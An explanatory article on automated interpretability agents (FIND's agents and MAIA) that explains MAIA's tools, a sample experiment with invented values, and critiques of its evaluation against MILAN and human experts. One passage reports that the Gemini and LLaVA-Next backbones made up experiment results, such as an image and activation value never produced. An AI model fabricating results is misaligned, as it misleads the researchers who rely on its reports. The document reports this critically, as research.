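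The agents usually found a function's general behaviour and missed its exceptions. They almost never discovered the corrupted part of a relation function, and described the corrupted versions in nearly the same words as the clean ones. This barely affected their scores, since only two of the ten tests came from the corrupted part. Corrupted relations even scored slightly higher than clean ones. Gordon (2024), in *AI agents help explain other AI systems*, quotes Rott Shaham's view that the agents probably sampled too little in the irregular areas. That plausibly explains why they overlooked a corrupted interval, but not the misplaced drop in the tanh function.

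### Starting from exemplars

The researchers also tested whether starting with a few inputs helped the agents. For entity and relation functions, they supplied ten inputs, two related to the function and eight unrelated. In one version, the model only read the outputs for these inputs and wrote a description, like a one-pass method. The researchers label this version "MILAN", though it uses the same language models as the agents and not MILAN's captioning model. In the other version, the model saw the same ten inputs and could then run its own experiments.

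| Backbone and function type | Experiments only | Ten inputs only | Ten inputs, then experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, entity | 39 | 81 | 88 |
| GPT-4, entity | 56 | 89 | 89 |
| GPT-3.5, relation | 37 | 64 | 68 |
| GPT-4, relation | 78 | 74 | 92 |

The paper's introduction presents the agents as better than non-interactive methods, but this depends on how they start. When the GPT-4 agent started without the ten inputs, it scored 33 points lower on entity functions than GPT-4 did by only reading them, and only four points higher on relations. This is probably because the agents began with common words such as "apple", "dog" and "car". "Car" happened to be right for road transport, but none of these words would produce a response from a function for arachnids, so the agent would have little to guide its next guess.

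When GPT-4 started with the ten inputs, running experiments added 18 points to its score on relations and nothing on entities. Those inputs were unusually helpful because people who knew the concept had chosen the related words. A real unit's exemplars come from a dataset and may mislead, as the pictures of dogs in bow ties do. The entity test therefore can't show whether experiments would correct a misleading start, which is the main reason for running them on a vision model.

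A later project on language models found no gain from experiments either. For *Automating interpretability with agents*, Parkhamchuk and Payne built an agent in late 2025 that could form hypotheses, run causal experiments and refine its explanations of a model's features. It scored about the same as Delphi, an existing automated pipeline for writing such explanations. Parkhamchuk and Payne were unsure whether the agent was too weak or the scores had a ceiling that hid any improvement.

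Schwettmann and colleagues regard FIND as a test of abilities that are necessary but not sufficient for an interpretability agent. A high score would not show that the agent can discover something useful about a real network. The agent also has only black-box access to each function, whereas most interpretability researchers look inside the model as well.

### What MAIA took over

Schwettmann and Rott Shaham also led the work on MAIA, which followed in 2024. MAIA keeps the AIA's loop of choosing inputs, reading outputs and revising the hypothesis. The team again tested the agent on systems with known answers, this time synthetic neurons that respond to images. The FIND paper had suggested giving agents two tools, exemplars and a way to generate new examples, and MAIA has both.

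Rott Shaham and colleagues saw the earlier agent's main shortcoming as exploring only through language, which limited the actions it could take. It could send the words "bow tie" to an entity function and read a number, but to test a unit in a vision model, an agent has to produce pictures and see them.

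## How MAIA runs experiments on a neuron, 2024

The language agents of 2023 had a single command, which sent text to a function. MAIA instead writes short Python programs, and its backbone, GPT-4V, can process the images they produce. At the start of a run, GPT-4V receives a task prompt, such as a request to describe unit 487 in layer 4 of CLIP. It also receives the specification of a small software library, or API (application programming interface), which explains each function and gives examples of its use.

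GPT-4V replies with a list of hypotheses and a program. Ordinary software runs the program on the subject model and returns the results as numbers and images. GPT-4V then revises its hypotheses and writes the next program. This repeats until GPT-4V writes a long description and a short label instead of another program.

In earlier systems by other researchers, text-only language models answered questions about images by writing programs that called vision models, with one program per question. Studying a neuron usually takes several rounds of experiments with partly visual results, so Rott Shaham and colleagues chose a backbone model that takes images as input. MAIA's use of code also makes it easy to extend, because adding a tool only requires adding a function to its library.

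### The neuron as a function

The library has two parts, `System` and `Tools`. `System` holds the unit under study. MAIA gives the name of a model, a layer and a unit number, and the software loads the model and finds the unit. MAIA can then pass a list of images to `system.neuron`, which returns the unit's activation on each image and a masked copy of that image.

FIND's agents saw only outputs such as numbers or words. The masked image also shows MAIA which part of the picture produced the response. For example, MAIA might generate an image of a dog in a bow tie sitting on a sofa and get a high activation. If the bright region covers the sofa's buttons instead of the dog's neck, MAIA has a new hypothesis that the activation value alone would not have suggested.

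Like the FIND agents, MAIA has only black-box access to what it studies, so the same code works on very different networks. MILAN needed thousands of human descriptions for training, but Rott Shaham and colleagues used MAIA on ResNet, CLIP and DINO without training a new model. `System` can also hold a classifier's score for a whole class, and the team used this to look for biases with MAIA.

### Finding, making and editing images

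`dataset_exemplars` runs the unit on ImageNet's validation images and returns the 15 with the highest activations, along with their activation values and masks. MILAN bases its whole description on about the same evidence. MAIA can start with any tool but often starts with this one, which is sensible given that GPT-4 did much worse on FIND's entity functions when it had to guess its first inputs.

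Oikarinen and Weng could trace little of a unit's effect to its top 15 images, so the API specification is too generous in describing the exemplars as a good approximation of the neuron's behaviour on real images.

When MAIA calls the tool, the software can also use the exemplars to set an activation threshold for later experiments. If later images score below the threshold, the experiment log includes an instruction to keep experimenting. This guards against a description based on images that barely activate the unit.

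**Generated images.** `text2image` sends MAIA's prompts to Stable Diffusion v1.5 and returns a picture for each one. The specification gives an example with three prompts: a fox and a rabbit watching a film under a starry sky, the same scene with a bear instead of the rabbit, and the original scene at sunrise. MAIA can use such sets to test fine distinctions or to put one object in several settings. Rott Shaham and colleagues show it using this method to test a unit that responds to tennis balls.

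However, pictures made from separate prompts differ in more than what the changed words describe. The second fox may be larger, face the other way, or sit in a different field. A difference in activation between two such pictures is therefore weaker evidence than the change Δ between a picture and an edited copy.

MAIA uses the `edit_images` tool to make controlled comparisons. It supplies a prompt for the original picture and an instruction for changing it. The tool generates the original, edits it with a model called InstructPix2Pix, and returns both versions. One example in the specification replaces a dog on the grass with a lion. Another starts with three pictures of a standing dog and makes the dog sit, run or eat.

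Editing also produces images that photo collections would rarely contain. In one experiment, MAIA added antelope horns to a horse. If a unit's exemplars are all antelopes, such an image helps show whether the unit responds to the horns or to the rest of the animal.

As specified, the tool starts from a prompt, so MAIA edits images generated by Stable Diffusion, not the ImageNet exemplars. The generated image may not activate the unit before any edit. If so, replacing its bow tie with a plain shirt would not change the activation, even if the unit responds to bow ties in photographs.

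### A second opinion and a log

To reduce confirmation bias, MAIA can send images to a new instance of GPT-4V that has no record of the earlier experiments. A model that has just listed "bow ties" as a hypothesis may tend to identify any dark shape under a chin as a bow tie. `describe_images` returns a description of the bright region in each image, and `summarize_images` returns what a group of images has in common. The specification reserves `describe_images` for generated images, and its examples use `summarize_images` on exemplars.

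Rott Shaham and colleagues observed that MAIA uses this second opinion when earlier hypotheses have failed or when the images contain a complicated mixture of things. Confirmation bias is probably most harmful when the first hypothesis seems to be working, and MAIA has less reason to use the second opinion then. The new instance does not start from MAIA's hypotheses, but it is the same model as the backbone, so it will tend to make the same visual mistakes.

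The last tool, `log_experiment`, records the activations, images, titles and any notes from an experiment. According to the specification, results that MAIA doesn't log are unavailable in later experiments. The researchers therefore instruct MAIA to end every program by calling the tool, but let it choose what to record, such as data that clearly supports or refutes a hypothesis. If MAIA logs only clear results, it can't go back to an ambiguous one when a later experiment makes it relevant.

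### Instructions for the investigation

The task prompt instructs MAIA to summarise what the activating images have in common after each experiment, without being influenced by its earlier hypotheses. MAIA should then write several hypotheses, including broad and narrow versions of the same concept, and combinations such as "dogs OR cars OR birds" in case the unit is polysemantic. Next, it should write one program to test them all. It may repeat an experiment if the result is unclear, and it should finish only when several experiments support its conclusion.

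The final description has to be selective and complete. "Dogs running on the grass" is better than "dog" if the unit responds only when the dogs are running and on grass, but the description must also include everything else the unit responds to. The researchers also ask for a shorter label, such as "grass surrounding animals" or "wheels on cars", and for a separate label for each concept when a unit responds to several.

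MAIA's prompt asks for the concepts that "maximally activate" the neuron, so MAIA has little reason to study weaker responses. Rott Shaham and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting descriptions cover only what strongly activates a unit and don't let a reader predict its full range of behaviour. For the ResNet-50 unit that responded strongly to snowmobiles and more weakly to dog-like animals, MAIA could answer the prompt perfectly without mentioning the animals.

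The other instruction is to update the hypotheses only if the new images have higher activations than those in previous experiments. This steers MAIA towards increasingly strong stimuli, but in a control experiment a low activation is often the useful result. For example, an activation near zero for a dog in a plain collar is good evidence against "dog", yet MAIA would not update its hypotheses if it followed the rule literally. The same prompt also includes an instruction to prove or disprove every hypothesis, which requires MAIA to take low activations seriously.

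### From exemplars to an edited image

The real unit in MIT CSAIL's account shows how MAIA's tools work together. The unit's exemplars suggested three candidates for what it detects: facial expressions, chins and neckties. These are hard to separate using photographs, because a close-up of a man in formal wear usually contains all three.

An edit can change one of them at a time. A program in MAIA's format might look like this, with invented prompts:

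```python
def run_experiment(system, tools):
    portraits = ["a man with a neutral expression, plain shirt"] * 3
    changes = ["replace the collar with a bow tie",
               "change the expression to a wide smile",
               "change the bare chin to a bearded chin"]
    pictures, titles = tools.edit_images(portraits, changes)
    values, masked = system.neuron(pictures)
    notes = tools.describe_images(masked, titles)
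    tools.log_experiment(values, masked, titles, notes)
```

The program makes three portraits and an edited copy of each, then measures all six. It asks the second instance of GPT-4V to describe the bright regions and logs everything. Suppose the unit's exemplars have activations between 8 and 11, and the program returns these invented values:

| Change to the portrait | Original | Edited copy | Δ |
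|---|---|---|---|
| Bow tie added | 2.1 | 9.4 | +7.3 |
| Smile added | 2.4 | 2.2 | −0.2 |
| Beard added | 1.9 | 2.8 | +0.9 |

Only the bow tie raises the activation to the level of the exemplars. The smile has almost no effect. The beard has a small effect, which could mean that the unit responds weakly to dark shapes below the mouth. MAIA would next have to test how general the concept is, perhaps with a necktie, a scarf and a ribbon on a gift box.

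MAIA's real experiment also pointed to the bow tie. MIT CSAIL quotes Rott Shaham as saying that this approach identifies the specific cause of a neuron's activity, "much like a real scientific experiment". MAIA also generated images of a bow tie on a pet and on a child to test whether a response to a bow tie carried over from one setting to another.

The analogy with a scientific experiment holds only if the edited picture differs from the original in the way MAIA specified and MAIA runs enough tests to rule out alternative explanations. Rott Shaham and colleagues report cases where each condition fails.

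### When the image tools ignore the instructions

InstructPix2Pix sometimes leaves in an object it was asked to remove, removes the wrong one, or changes too much or too little of the picture. It has trouble with instructions about the relative positions of objects, and with unusual changes, such as replacing a person with a vase. The changes an experiment needs are often unusual, because ordinary photographs already cover the usual combinations.

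Stable Diffusion has similar problems. Given a prompt for a flagpole without a flag, it may draw the flag anyway. It sometimes adds or leaves out parts of the scene, and it may attach a property to the wrong object. A prompt for a man in a red tie beside a blue car could produce a blue tie.

These errors matter because MAIA identifies each picture by its prompt. Suppose it asks for a portrait without a bow tie, but the generator draws a bow tie anyway. If the unit's activation is high, the log lists a high value next to the title "portrait without a bow tie", and MAIA may conclude that the unit doesn't need a bow tie. It could discover the mistake by looking at the picture or asking for a description, but the researchers report that tool errors sometimes confuse MAIA and lead it to the wrong answer.

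MAIA's API specification includes a warning, marked as important, to avoid words like "remove" in editing instructions and use forms like "replace ... with ..." or "change the color of ... to ..." instead. For example, MAIA should replace a bow tie with a plain shirt rather than remove it. This reduces failed edits but doesn't eliminate them.

Replacing the bow tie with a plain shirt also makes the result harder to interpret, because the edit adds the shirt as well as removing the bow tie. If the activation falls from 9 to 2, the missing bow tie is the likely reason, but the white cloth under the chin might also have lowered it. MAIA could check by replacing the bow tie with several different things. If the activation falls each time, that points more strongly to the missing bow tie, because its removal is the only change the edits share.

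MAIA's descriptions improved when the team replaced the image generator Stable Diffusion with OpenAI's DALL-E 3. They took this as a sign that the quality of its tools limits MAIA more than its ability to use them. However, commercial generators came with usage fees and request limits, which become a burden when every neuron needs many images.

### Stopping after one good image

MAIA's other main problem is that it sometimes stops too early, and better images would not fix this. The researchers found that when MAIA generates an image that activates a neuron more than any of the exemplars, it may treat that one image as showing what the neuron responds to, write a label that fits it and end the run. In their example, MAIA generated an underwater scene that activated the unit more than the exemplars had, then settled on an overly specific description without further testing.

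An image can get a high activation for reasons unrelated to its subject. An underwater picture is mostly blue, with soft light from above and few sharp edges, and the unit might respond to any of these. Generated images also differ from photographs in texture and colour. To narrow down the cause, MAIA could have used a single program to generate a blue wall, a cloudy sky and a black-and-white underwater scene.

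The task prompt may contribute to this behaviour. It makes higher activations the condition for updating a hypothesis, and the log's reminder to continue no longer applies once an image activates the neuron more strongly than the exemplars. MAIA is still instructed to support its conclusion with multiple experiments, but it has to decide for itself whether it has done so. The researchers don't test this explanation, and the backbone may well have the same tendency under a different prompt.

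The second instance of GPT-4V can't catch the mistake either. It can correctly confirm that the picture shows an underwater scene, but finding out whether other kinds of pictures would activate the neuron as strongly takes more experiments. Rott Shaham and colleagues warn more generally that MAIA draws conclusions from small samples. SAIA, a successor from late 2025, adds a step in which the agent checks its own conclusions.

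### Other backbones

The team also tried replacing GPT-4V with LLaVA-Next, an open model, and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, which were free to use. Both could follow the task instructions and write code that used the library, but they performed much worse than GPT-4V. They tended to describe the resulting images instead of using them to revise a hypothesis. The researchers suspected that both had been trained to write captions and thought further training might help.

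Both models also made up results. After an experiment with the prompt "a dog standing on the grass", Gemini reported an image of a cat lying on the grass with an activation of 14.21, but the experiment had produced neither the image nor the value. The prompt came from the examples in the API specification, which both models often copied instead of designing their own experiments.

Gemini sometimes called a function from the wrong part of the library, and LLaVA-Next often wrote code that did not run. LLaVA-Next could also take only one image at a time. When the researchers gave it several in a row, it mostly analysed the last one. This is a serious handicap for an agent that has to compare an image with its edited copy.

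These two models are now old, so their failures are a poor guide to how current models would perform as backbones. The failures do show how much MAIA's performance depended on GPT-4V, because the library, prompts and image tools were the same in each case and did not produce a working experimenter without a capable backbone.

### What a person still has to check

Rott Shaham and colleagues conclude that MAIA can support human oversight of AI systems but can't replace it, because someone still has to catch failed edits and hasty conclusions. Some of this checking is quick because the log keeps images next to their titles, so a person can see whether a picture meant to show a plain shirt actually does. A person can also easily notice when a label rests on a single image.

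A test that MAIA never ran is harder to notice. The researchers caution that MAIA's failure to find evidence of a behavior doesn't show that the behavior is absent, and that its explanations don't formally verify how a system behaves. If the bow-tie unit also responded to windmills but MAIA never generated an image of one, MAIA would return the label "bow ties", and every experiment in the log would support that label.

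## How MAIA's descriptions scored against MILAN and human experts

Supporting experiments don't prove that a description is right, so Rott Shaham and colleagues also checked MAIA's descriptions independently. For real units, they tested whether a description predicted the unit's response to images that weren't used to write it, which is the best available check. For artificial units, they compared the description with the known answer. In both tests, they compared MAIA with human experts and with MILAN, which captions the images that activate a unit most strongly in one pass.

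### From a description to a score

The prediction test is called predictive evaluation. If a description is right, pictures made to fit it should activate the unit more than unrelated pictures. The test has four steps for each unit:

1. GPT-4 reads each description of the unit and writes seven prompts for images that should activate it strongly, plus seven for neutral images. For the label "intricate masks", the fitting prompts include a Venetian mask and a tribal mask, and the neutral ones include a red bus and a field of flowers.
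2. The software pools the prompts from all descriptions of the unit. MILAN, MAIA and a human expert contribute 14 each, which makes 42.
3. A separate instance of GPT-4 takes one description at a time and picks the seven prompts in the pool that fit it best and the seven that fit it least.
4. DALL-E 3 draws the pictures, and the software measures the unit's activation on each one. The description receives two scores, its average activation on the fitting images and its average on the neutral images.

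A good description has a high first score and a low second one.

Pooling the prompts helps expose incomplete descriptions. The researchers give the example of a unit that responds to both trains and dogs. Suppose one method labels it "trains". If the test used only prompts written from that label, the fitting pictures would all show trains, the neutral ones would probably show neither, and the label would score very well. But if another method's label mentions dogs, the pool also contains prompts about dogs. GPT-4 may pick these as neutral prompts for "trains", and the high activations on the dog pictures then lower the label's score.

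This only works if at least one method has identified the dogs. Rott Shaham and colleagues acknowledge that the test mainly compares the methods with one another and relies on them to supply relevant prompts. If the bow-tie unit also responded to windmills but MILAN, MAIA and the expert all missed this, the pool would contain no windmills and all three descriptions could still score well.

The scores are raw activations, whose scale differs between layers and between networks. A score of 3.5 in ResNet-152 therefore isn't better than 1.9 in DINO, and units with large activations influence an average more than other units do. The researchers report that the ranking of the methods stayed the same when they normalised the activations by percentile.

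### Three hundred real units

The team tested ResNet-152, DINO and CLIP's ResNet-50 image encoder, randomly sampling 100 units from each across early and late layers. MILAN and MAIA described all 300 units, and eight researchers described a random quarter of them. The researchers received MAIA's task prompt, wrote programs with the same library and returned their answers in the same format.

Three hundred units is a small sample for networks of this size, but running MAIA is expensive. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reports that describing 100 ResNet-50 units cost about $65 and 100 ViT units $116, even with a newer and cheaper backbone.

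The average activations on the fitting images were:

| Subject model | MILAN | MAIA | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 2.99 | 3.50 | 4.15 |
| DINO | 1.03 | 1.93 | 1.97 |
| CLIP | 2.79 | 3.41 | 3.29 |

MAIA scored higher than MILAN on all three models. The human experts were clearly ahead of MAIA on ResNet-152, level with it on DINO and slightly behind on CLIP. The researchers describe MAIA as often on par with the experts. However, the human averages come from about 25 units per model and those for MAIA and MILAN from 100, so small differences between MAIA and the experts mean little.

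The gain over MILAN is very uneven across layers, as the scores on fitting images for ResNet-152 and DINO show:

| Layer | Units | MILAN | MAIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, first convolution | 10 | 7.23 | 7.28 |
| ResNet-152, block 1 | 15 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| ResNet-152, block 2 | 20 | 0.98 | 1.02 |
| ResNet-152, block 3 | 25 | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| ResNet-152, block 4 | 30 | 5.41 | 7.10 |
| DINO, layer 1 | 5 | 1.10 | 1.19 |
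| DINO, layer 3 | 5 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| DINO, layer 5 | 20 | 0.85 | 1.33 |
| DINO, layer 7 | 20 | 1.42 | 1.67 |
| DINO, layer 9 | 25 | 3.50 | 6.31 |
| DINO, layer 11 | 25 | −1.56 | −1.41 |

In ResNet-152, MAIA and MILAN score within 0.05 of each other everywhere except the last block, which accounts for nearly all of MAIA's gain. In DINO, layer 9 accounts for almost four fifths of the gain. In CLIP, most of the gain also comes from the late layers.

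A likely reason is that early units respond to things like edges, colours and textures, which occur in almost any picture. The prompt "a red bus" counts as neutral for the label "diagonal lines", but a picture of a bus contains plenty of them. If the fitting and neutral pictures activate the unit about equally, a better description can't score higher. Late units respond to objects and scenes, which a prompt can easily include or leave out. MAIA's advantage is therefore mostly in the late layers, which matter for audits and where units detect things like faces or backgrounds. The network-wide averages depend on how many late units the sample includes.

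### An error in the DINO averages

MAIA's printed average of 0.54 on neutral images for DINO is probably a mistake. Averaging the layer rows, weighted by number of units, gives about −0.22. The average can be negative because DINO's units, unlike those of ResNet-152, can have negative activations. The lower value also agrees better with the researchers' statement that neutral activations were similar across methods. The February 2025 revision of the 2024 paper still has 0.54. Using −0.22 instead raises the difference between MAIA's fitting and neutral scores from 1.39 to 2.15.

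The experts' averages for DINO don't match their layer rows either. The paper reports 1.97 for fitting images and −0.23 for neutral ones, but the rows average 2.75 and −0.55. Weighting could explain part of the discrepancy, because the experts described only a quarter of the units and may have covered some layers more than others. If the rows are right, the difference between fitting and neutral scores is 3.30 for the experts and 2.15 for MAIA, which would put MAIA well behind the experts on DINO rather than level with them.

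### Asking people to predict real photographs

All the pictures in the predictive evaluation came from DALL-E 3, and a unit may respond differently to generated pictures than to photographs. Using generated pictures could also favour MAIA and the experts over MILAN, because only they had tested their hypotheses on such pictures.

An additional experiment by Rott Shaham and colleagues used photographs and human participants. Each participant read one description of a unit, for example that it responds to hands using weightlifting equipment, and saw four sets of four ImageNet pictures. The pictures in one set strongly activated the unit, and the other three sets were random. The participant had to pick the set that matched the description, and guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. The test covered the units that the experts had described, about 25 per model, and ten people did each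 task. The table gives the percentage of correct choices:

| Subject model | MILAN | MAIA | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 66.0 | 78.5 | 85.5 |
| CLIP | 57.2 | 65.2 | 69.6 |
| DINO | 48.0 | 67.4 | 81.2 |

The margins of error are four to six points. MAIA's descriptions were more useful than MILAN's for all three models, by 8 to 19 points, so its lead doesn't depend on generated test images. The experts' descriptions were more useful than MAIA's for all three, though the difference on CLIP is within the margin of error. On each model, MAIA's score was about 60 per cent of the way from MILAN's to the experts'. The gap between MAIA and the experts was largest on DINO, which is further evidence against the near-tie in the printed averages.

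The photographs came from the ImageNet validation set, as do the images in MAIA's exemplar tool. The strongly activating sets may therefore include pictures that MAIA and the experts had already seen. If so, the test measures how well they summarised those pictures more than how well they predicted new ones.

The task is also too easy to distinguish between similar descriptions. For the bow-tie unit, one set would show dogs in bow ties and the others random objects, so someone who read "dogs" would pick the right set as easily as someone who read "bow ties". The researchers chose this format over ranking images by activation because the descriptions leave out weaker responses, which participants would have needed for ranking.

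### Synthetic neurons with a known answer

For the artificial units, Rott Shaham and colleagues followed the approach of FIND, the 2023 collection of functions with known descriptions, and built synthetic neurons that respond to images. Each neuron combines two existing models. The first is Grounded DINO, an object detector unrelated to the DINO subject model. It takes a picture and a text such as "stripes", draws boxes around the parts that match, and gives each box a confidence score. The software drops boxes below thresholds of 0.3 for the box and 0.25 for its match with the text. The second model, Segment Anything (SAM), traces the exact outline of the object in each remaining box.

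The software then merges the outlines and thickens them to resemble a real unit's activation map. It returns the masked picture, with the detector's confidence as the activation. MAIA calls a synthetic neuron the same way as a real one. The synthetic neuron's exemplars are the 15 images that activate it most in CC3M, a large collection of captioned web images.

There are three types of synthetic neuron:

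| Type | Number listed | Behaviour | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single concept | 45 | responds to one concept | stripes; tail; pizza |
| Either-or | 24 | responds to either of two concepts | dog or car; fire or fur |
| Conditional | 19 | responds to one concept only when another is present | dog, if there is a leash; suit, if there is a tie |

The paper gives the total as 85, though its list has 88 entries. The either-or neurons imitate polysemantic units, except that when both concepts are in the picture, the activation is the mean of the two confidence scores. If a picture of a dog gives 0.8 and a picture of a car gives 0.4, a picture with both would give 0.6. Adding the car would lower the activation, so an agent could wrongly conclude that the neuron doesn't respond to cars.

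The conditional neurons are the closest to the bow-tie problem, because all the exemplars of the dog-and-leash neuron should show dogs on leashes.

All the concepts come from MILANNOTATIONS, the dataset of human descriptions on which MILAN was trained, so the vocabulary shouldn't put MILAN at a disadvantage. The researchers checked by hand that the two models could reliably find each concept. This limits the neurons to fairly simple concepts, so they can't imitate edge detectors or a unit that responds to the spoke pattern shared by flower petals and bicycle wheels. They resemble the late-layer units on which MAIA did best, and provide little evidence about early layers.

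### Human judges pick the better description

The team compared descriptions with the known answers using a two-alternative forced choice (2AFC) test. A judge sees the true label and two descriptions from different sources, and must pick the one that matches the label better. For the label "tail", the descriptions might be "fluffy and textured animal tails" and "circular objects and animals". Ten Amazon Mechanical Turk workers judged each comparison.

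| Comparison | Share of choices for the first-named |
|---|---|
| MAIA against MILAN | 0.73 |
| MAIA against human experts | 0.53 |
| Human experts against MILAN | 0.83 |

The experts had described only a quarter of the synthetic neurons, so the comparisons that involve them use this smaller set. The researchers report that judges slightly preferred MAIA's labels to the experts' and attach a 95 per cent confidence interval of ±0.001 to the 0.53. That interval is far too narrow. A quarter of 85 neurons is about 21, and with ten judges each there would be about 210 choices. The standard error is then

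√(0.53 × 0.47 / 210) ≈ 0.034,

which gives an interval of roughly ±0.07, or wider if judges tend to agree about the same neuron. The result is a tie. The 0.73 against MILAN is secure, because with about 850 choices the interval would be around ±0.03.

Each share combines all three types of neuron, so we can't tell whether MAIA described conditional neurons better than MILAN did, which is where experiments should help most. The judges also only picked the better of two descriptions, which could still be incomplete. For a neuron that detects "dog, if there is a leash", a judge would prefer "dogs" to "outdoor scenes", although "dogs" misses the condition.

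The team also ran the predictive evaluation on the synthetic neurons. MAIA's descriptions predicted activations better than MILAN's and about as well as the experts'.

### Taking tools away from MAIA

Rott Shaham and colleagues then changed MAIA's tools to see which ones mattered. In one version, MAIA could look only at exemplars and couldn't generate images. In another, it could generate images but not look at exemplars. A further version had all the tools, with DALL-E 3 in place of Stable Diffusion as the image generator. They tested these on the quarter of the units that the experts had described, and scored them with the predictive evaluation. Each cell of the table gives the average activation on fitting images, followed by the average on neutral images:

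| Subject model | ImageNet | SD-v1.5 | DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 3.53 / 1.54 | 3.56 / 1.33 | 4.64 / 1.53 |
| DINO | 1.48 / −0.37 | 1.98 / −0.23 | 1.88 / −0.27 |
| CLIP | 2.34 / 1.90 | 3.62 / 1.75 | 4.34 / 1.90 |

The column headings are the paper's, and they give only the source of MAIA's images. "ImageNet" is the version with exemplars only, and "DALL-E 3" is the version with the new generator. "SD-v1.5" (Stable Diffusion v1.5) could be either the version with generated images only or the standard MAIA, which uses the same generator along with exemplars. The table has only three columns, although there are four versions, three altered and one standard.

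The column's scores seem to be the standard MAIA's, since they are close to its averages over all 100 units per model, which were 3.50, 1.93 and 3.41. The paper also uses the column as the baseline for DALL-E 3, which makes most sense if only the image generator differs between the two. But the paper lists generated images alone as one of the settings tested, and the table would have no scores for that setting if the column showed the standard MAIA.

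On either reading, MAIA could test its hypotheses on new images in the SD-v1.5 column but not in the ImageNet column. This ability raised the score on fitting images by 0.03 on ResNet-152, 0.50 on DINO and 1.28 on CLIP. If the SD-v1.5 column shows the version without exemplars, the full system probably gained more than this over exemplars alone, because the researchers report that neither reduced version matched the full system's average accuracy.

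The difference is clearest on CLIP. With exemplars alone, the fitting images activated the units only 0.44 more than the neutral ones, compared with 1.87 in the SD-v1.5 column. CLIP's units may respond to broader or more abstract concepts than a classifier's units do, which would make them harder to guess from 15 photographs, but the team didn't test this.

Switching to DALL-E 3 raised MAIA's scores on ResNet-152 and CLIP by 1.08 and 0.72, but slightly lowered its score on DINO. The researchers credited the better image generator. The gain might also come from DALL-E 3 generating the test pictures, since a version of MAIA that experiments with DALL-E 3 can learn how a unit responds to the same kind of picture later used to score its description. The team could have separated the two explanations by scoring both versions on photographs or on pictures from a third generator.

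### Better experiments or a better backbone?

The researchers present MAIA's lead over MILAN as evidence that experimenting produces better descriptions than captioning a fixed set of exemplars, but the two systems also use different models. MAIA runs on GPT-4V, one of the strongest vision-language models of its time, while MILAN uses a small captioning model from 2022. A peer review of MILAN, reprinted in *SC4ANM* (2025), a study of novelty in academic papers, identifies the captioner as SAT, an image-captioning design from 2015, and the language model as a two-layer LSTM, a type of network that predates the models behind today's chatbots.

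MILAN's training data were also weak. Besides the low agreement between annotators, Bai and colleagues found that the descriptions in MILANNOTATIONS often missed the unit's concept. When they scored several methods against these descriptions, labelling every unit "depictions" scored higher than all of them, including MILAN. They argued that the dataset is unreliable for evaluation, but MILAN was also trained on the same descriptions. MILAN's paper, *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, cautions that its labels are partial and potentially noisy.

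The evaluation may also favor MAIA for reasons unrelated to its experiments. MAIA is prompted to find concepts that maximally activate the unit, and descriptions score well on the test if they lead to high activations. MILAN instead looks for a phrase that people would use for a unit's exemplars more than for those of other units. GPT-4 also turns the descriptions into prompts for the test, and it may do this more easily with detailed sentences from a closely related model than with MILAN's two or three words.

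The tool experiment comes closest to a fair comparison between MAIA and MILAN. One version of MAIA had the same backbone and task prompt as the other versions but could use only exemplars, the kind of evidence MILAN uses. If experiments were the main reason for MAIA's lead, this version should do about as well as MILAN and clearly worse than the versions that can generate images.

| Subject model | MILAN, all units | MAIA, exemplars only | MAIA, SD-v1.5 column |
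|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 2.99 | 3.53 | 3.56 |
| DINO | 1.03 | 1.48 | 1.98 |
| CLIP | 2.79 | 2.34 | 3.62 |

The source of the lead over MILAN seems to differ between the models. On ResNet-152, GPT-4V did as well with exemplars alone as with generated images, so the lead probably comes from the GPT-4V backbone. On DINO, switching to GPT-4V and adding generated images each account for about half of the gain. On CLIP, GPT-4V did no better than MILAN with exemplars alone, and the whole gain came with the generated images.

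These comparisons are rough because MILAN's scores cover 100 units per model and the other two columns only about 25, and a subset that small can easily have a higher or lower average activation than the full set. The paper reports no margins of error for the tool experiment, and with so few units, a handful of strongly activating ones could change the results. The version limited to exemplars also isn't a true one-pass method, since it is still an agent that can re-examine the exemplars or ask for a second opinion before it answers.

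Results in FIND were also mixed. When GPT-4 began with well-chosen inputs, running further experiments helped it with relation functions but not with entity functions. Experiments probably add little when the exemplars already make the concept obvious, as may be the case for many late units of an ImageNet classifier, whose exemplars are 15 clear photographs of one kind of object.

Rott Shaham and colleagues consider MILAN a relevant baseline, but they point out that describing units is only part of what MAIA can do. That is a reasonable defence of MAIA's usefulness, though it doesn't show what produced the higher scores. Finding out would require having GPT-4V describe the exemplars of all 300 units in a single pass and scoring those descriptions alongside MAIA's in the predictive evaluation. The team did once replace MILAN with GPT-4V, in an experiment on choosing reliable units for a classifier,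 and GPT-4V did worse than the original MILAN.

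## What MAIA found about spurious features and biased classifiers

Rott Shaham and colleagues tried using MAIA to repair and audit image classifiers. MAIA picked out the units of a dog classifier that didn't depend on the background, and the researchers rebuilt the classifier from those units. They compared its accuracy with that of several alternatives. MAIA also looked for kinds of pictures for which an ImageNet classifier gives the correct class unusually low scores, but this audit produced only examples.

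### Dog breeds tied to backgrounds

The repair experiment used Spawrious, a 2023 collection of artificially generated pictures of labradors, Welsh corgis, bulldogs and dachshunds in settings such as a beach, a desert, a jungle or snow. In the training pictures, each breed goes with a particular setting, which makes the setting a spurious feature. The test pictures pair breeds and settings differently. If corgis mostly appear on beaches in training, a network that has learned to recognise sand will do well on those pictures and then classify a bulldog on a beach as a corgi.

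Rott Shaham and colleagues chose Spawrious because its task is more complex than those in older two-class benchmarks, such as telling waterbirds from landbirds. They trained a ResNet-18 for one pass through 22,810 pictures and held back 2,534 pictures with the same pairings for validation. The network scores each breed with a weighted sum of the activations of the 512 units in its final layer.

A known way to repair such a classifier is to refit only these weights on balanced data, in which every breed appears equally often in every setting. The sand detector then no longer predicts the breed, so its weight shrinks. But to collect balanced data, someone has to know that the setting is the problem. The researchers tested how well MAIA could do without balanced data. It could look at the pictures from the unbalanced validation set that activated a unit most, and run its own experiments.

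Before MAIA started, the researchers cut the 512 units to 50 with L1-regularised logistic regression. Logistic regression predicts the breed from a weighted sum of the activations, and the L1 version also charges for the size of the weights *w*. It minimises

prediction error + λ Σ |w|.

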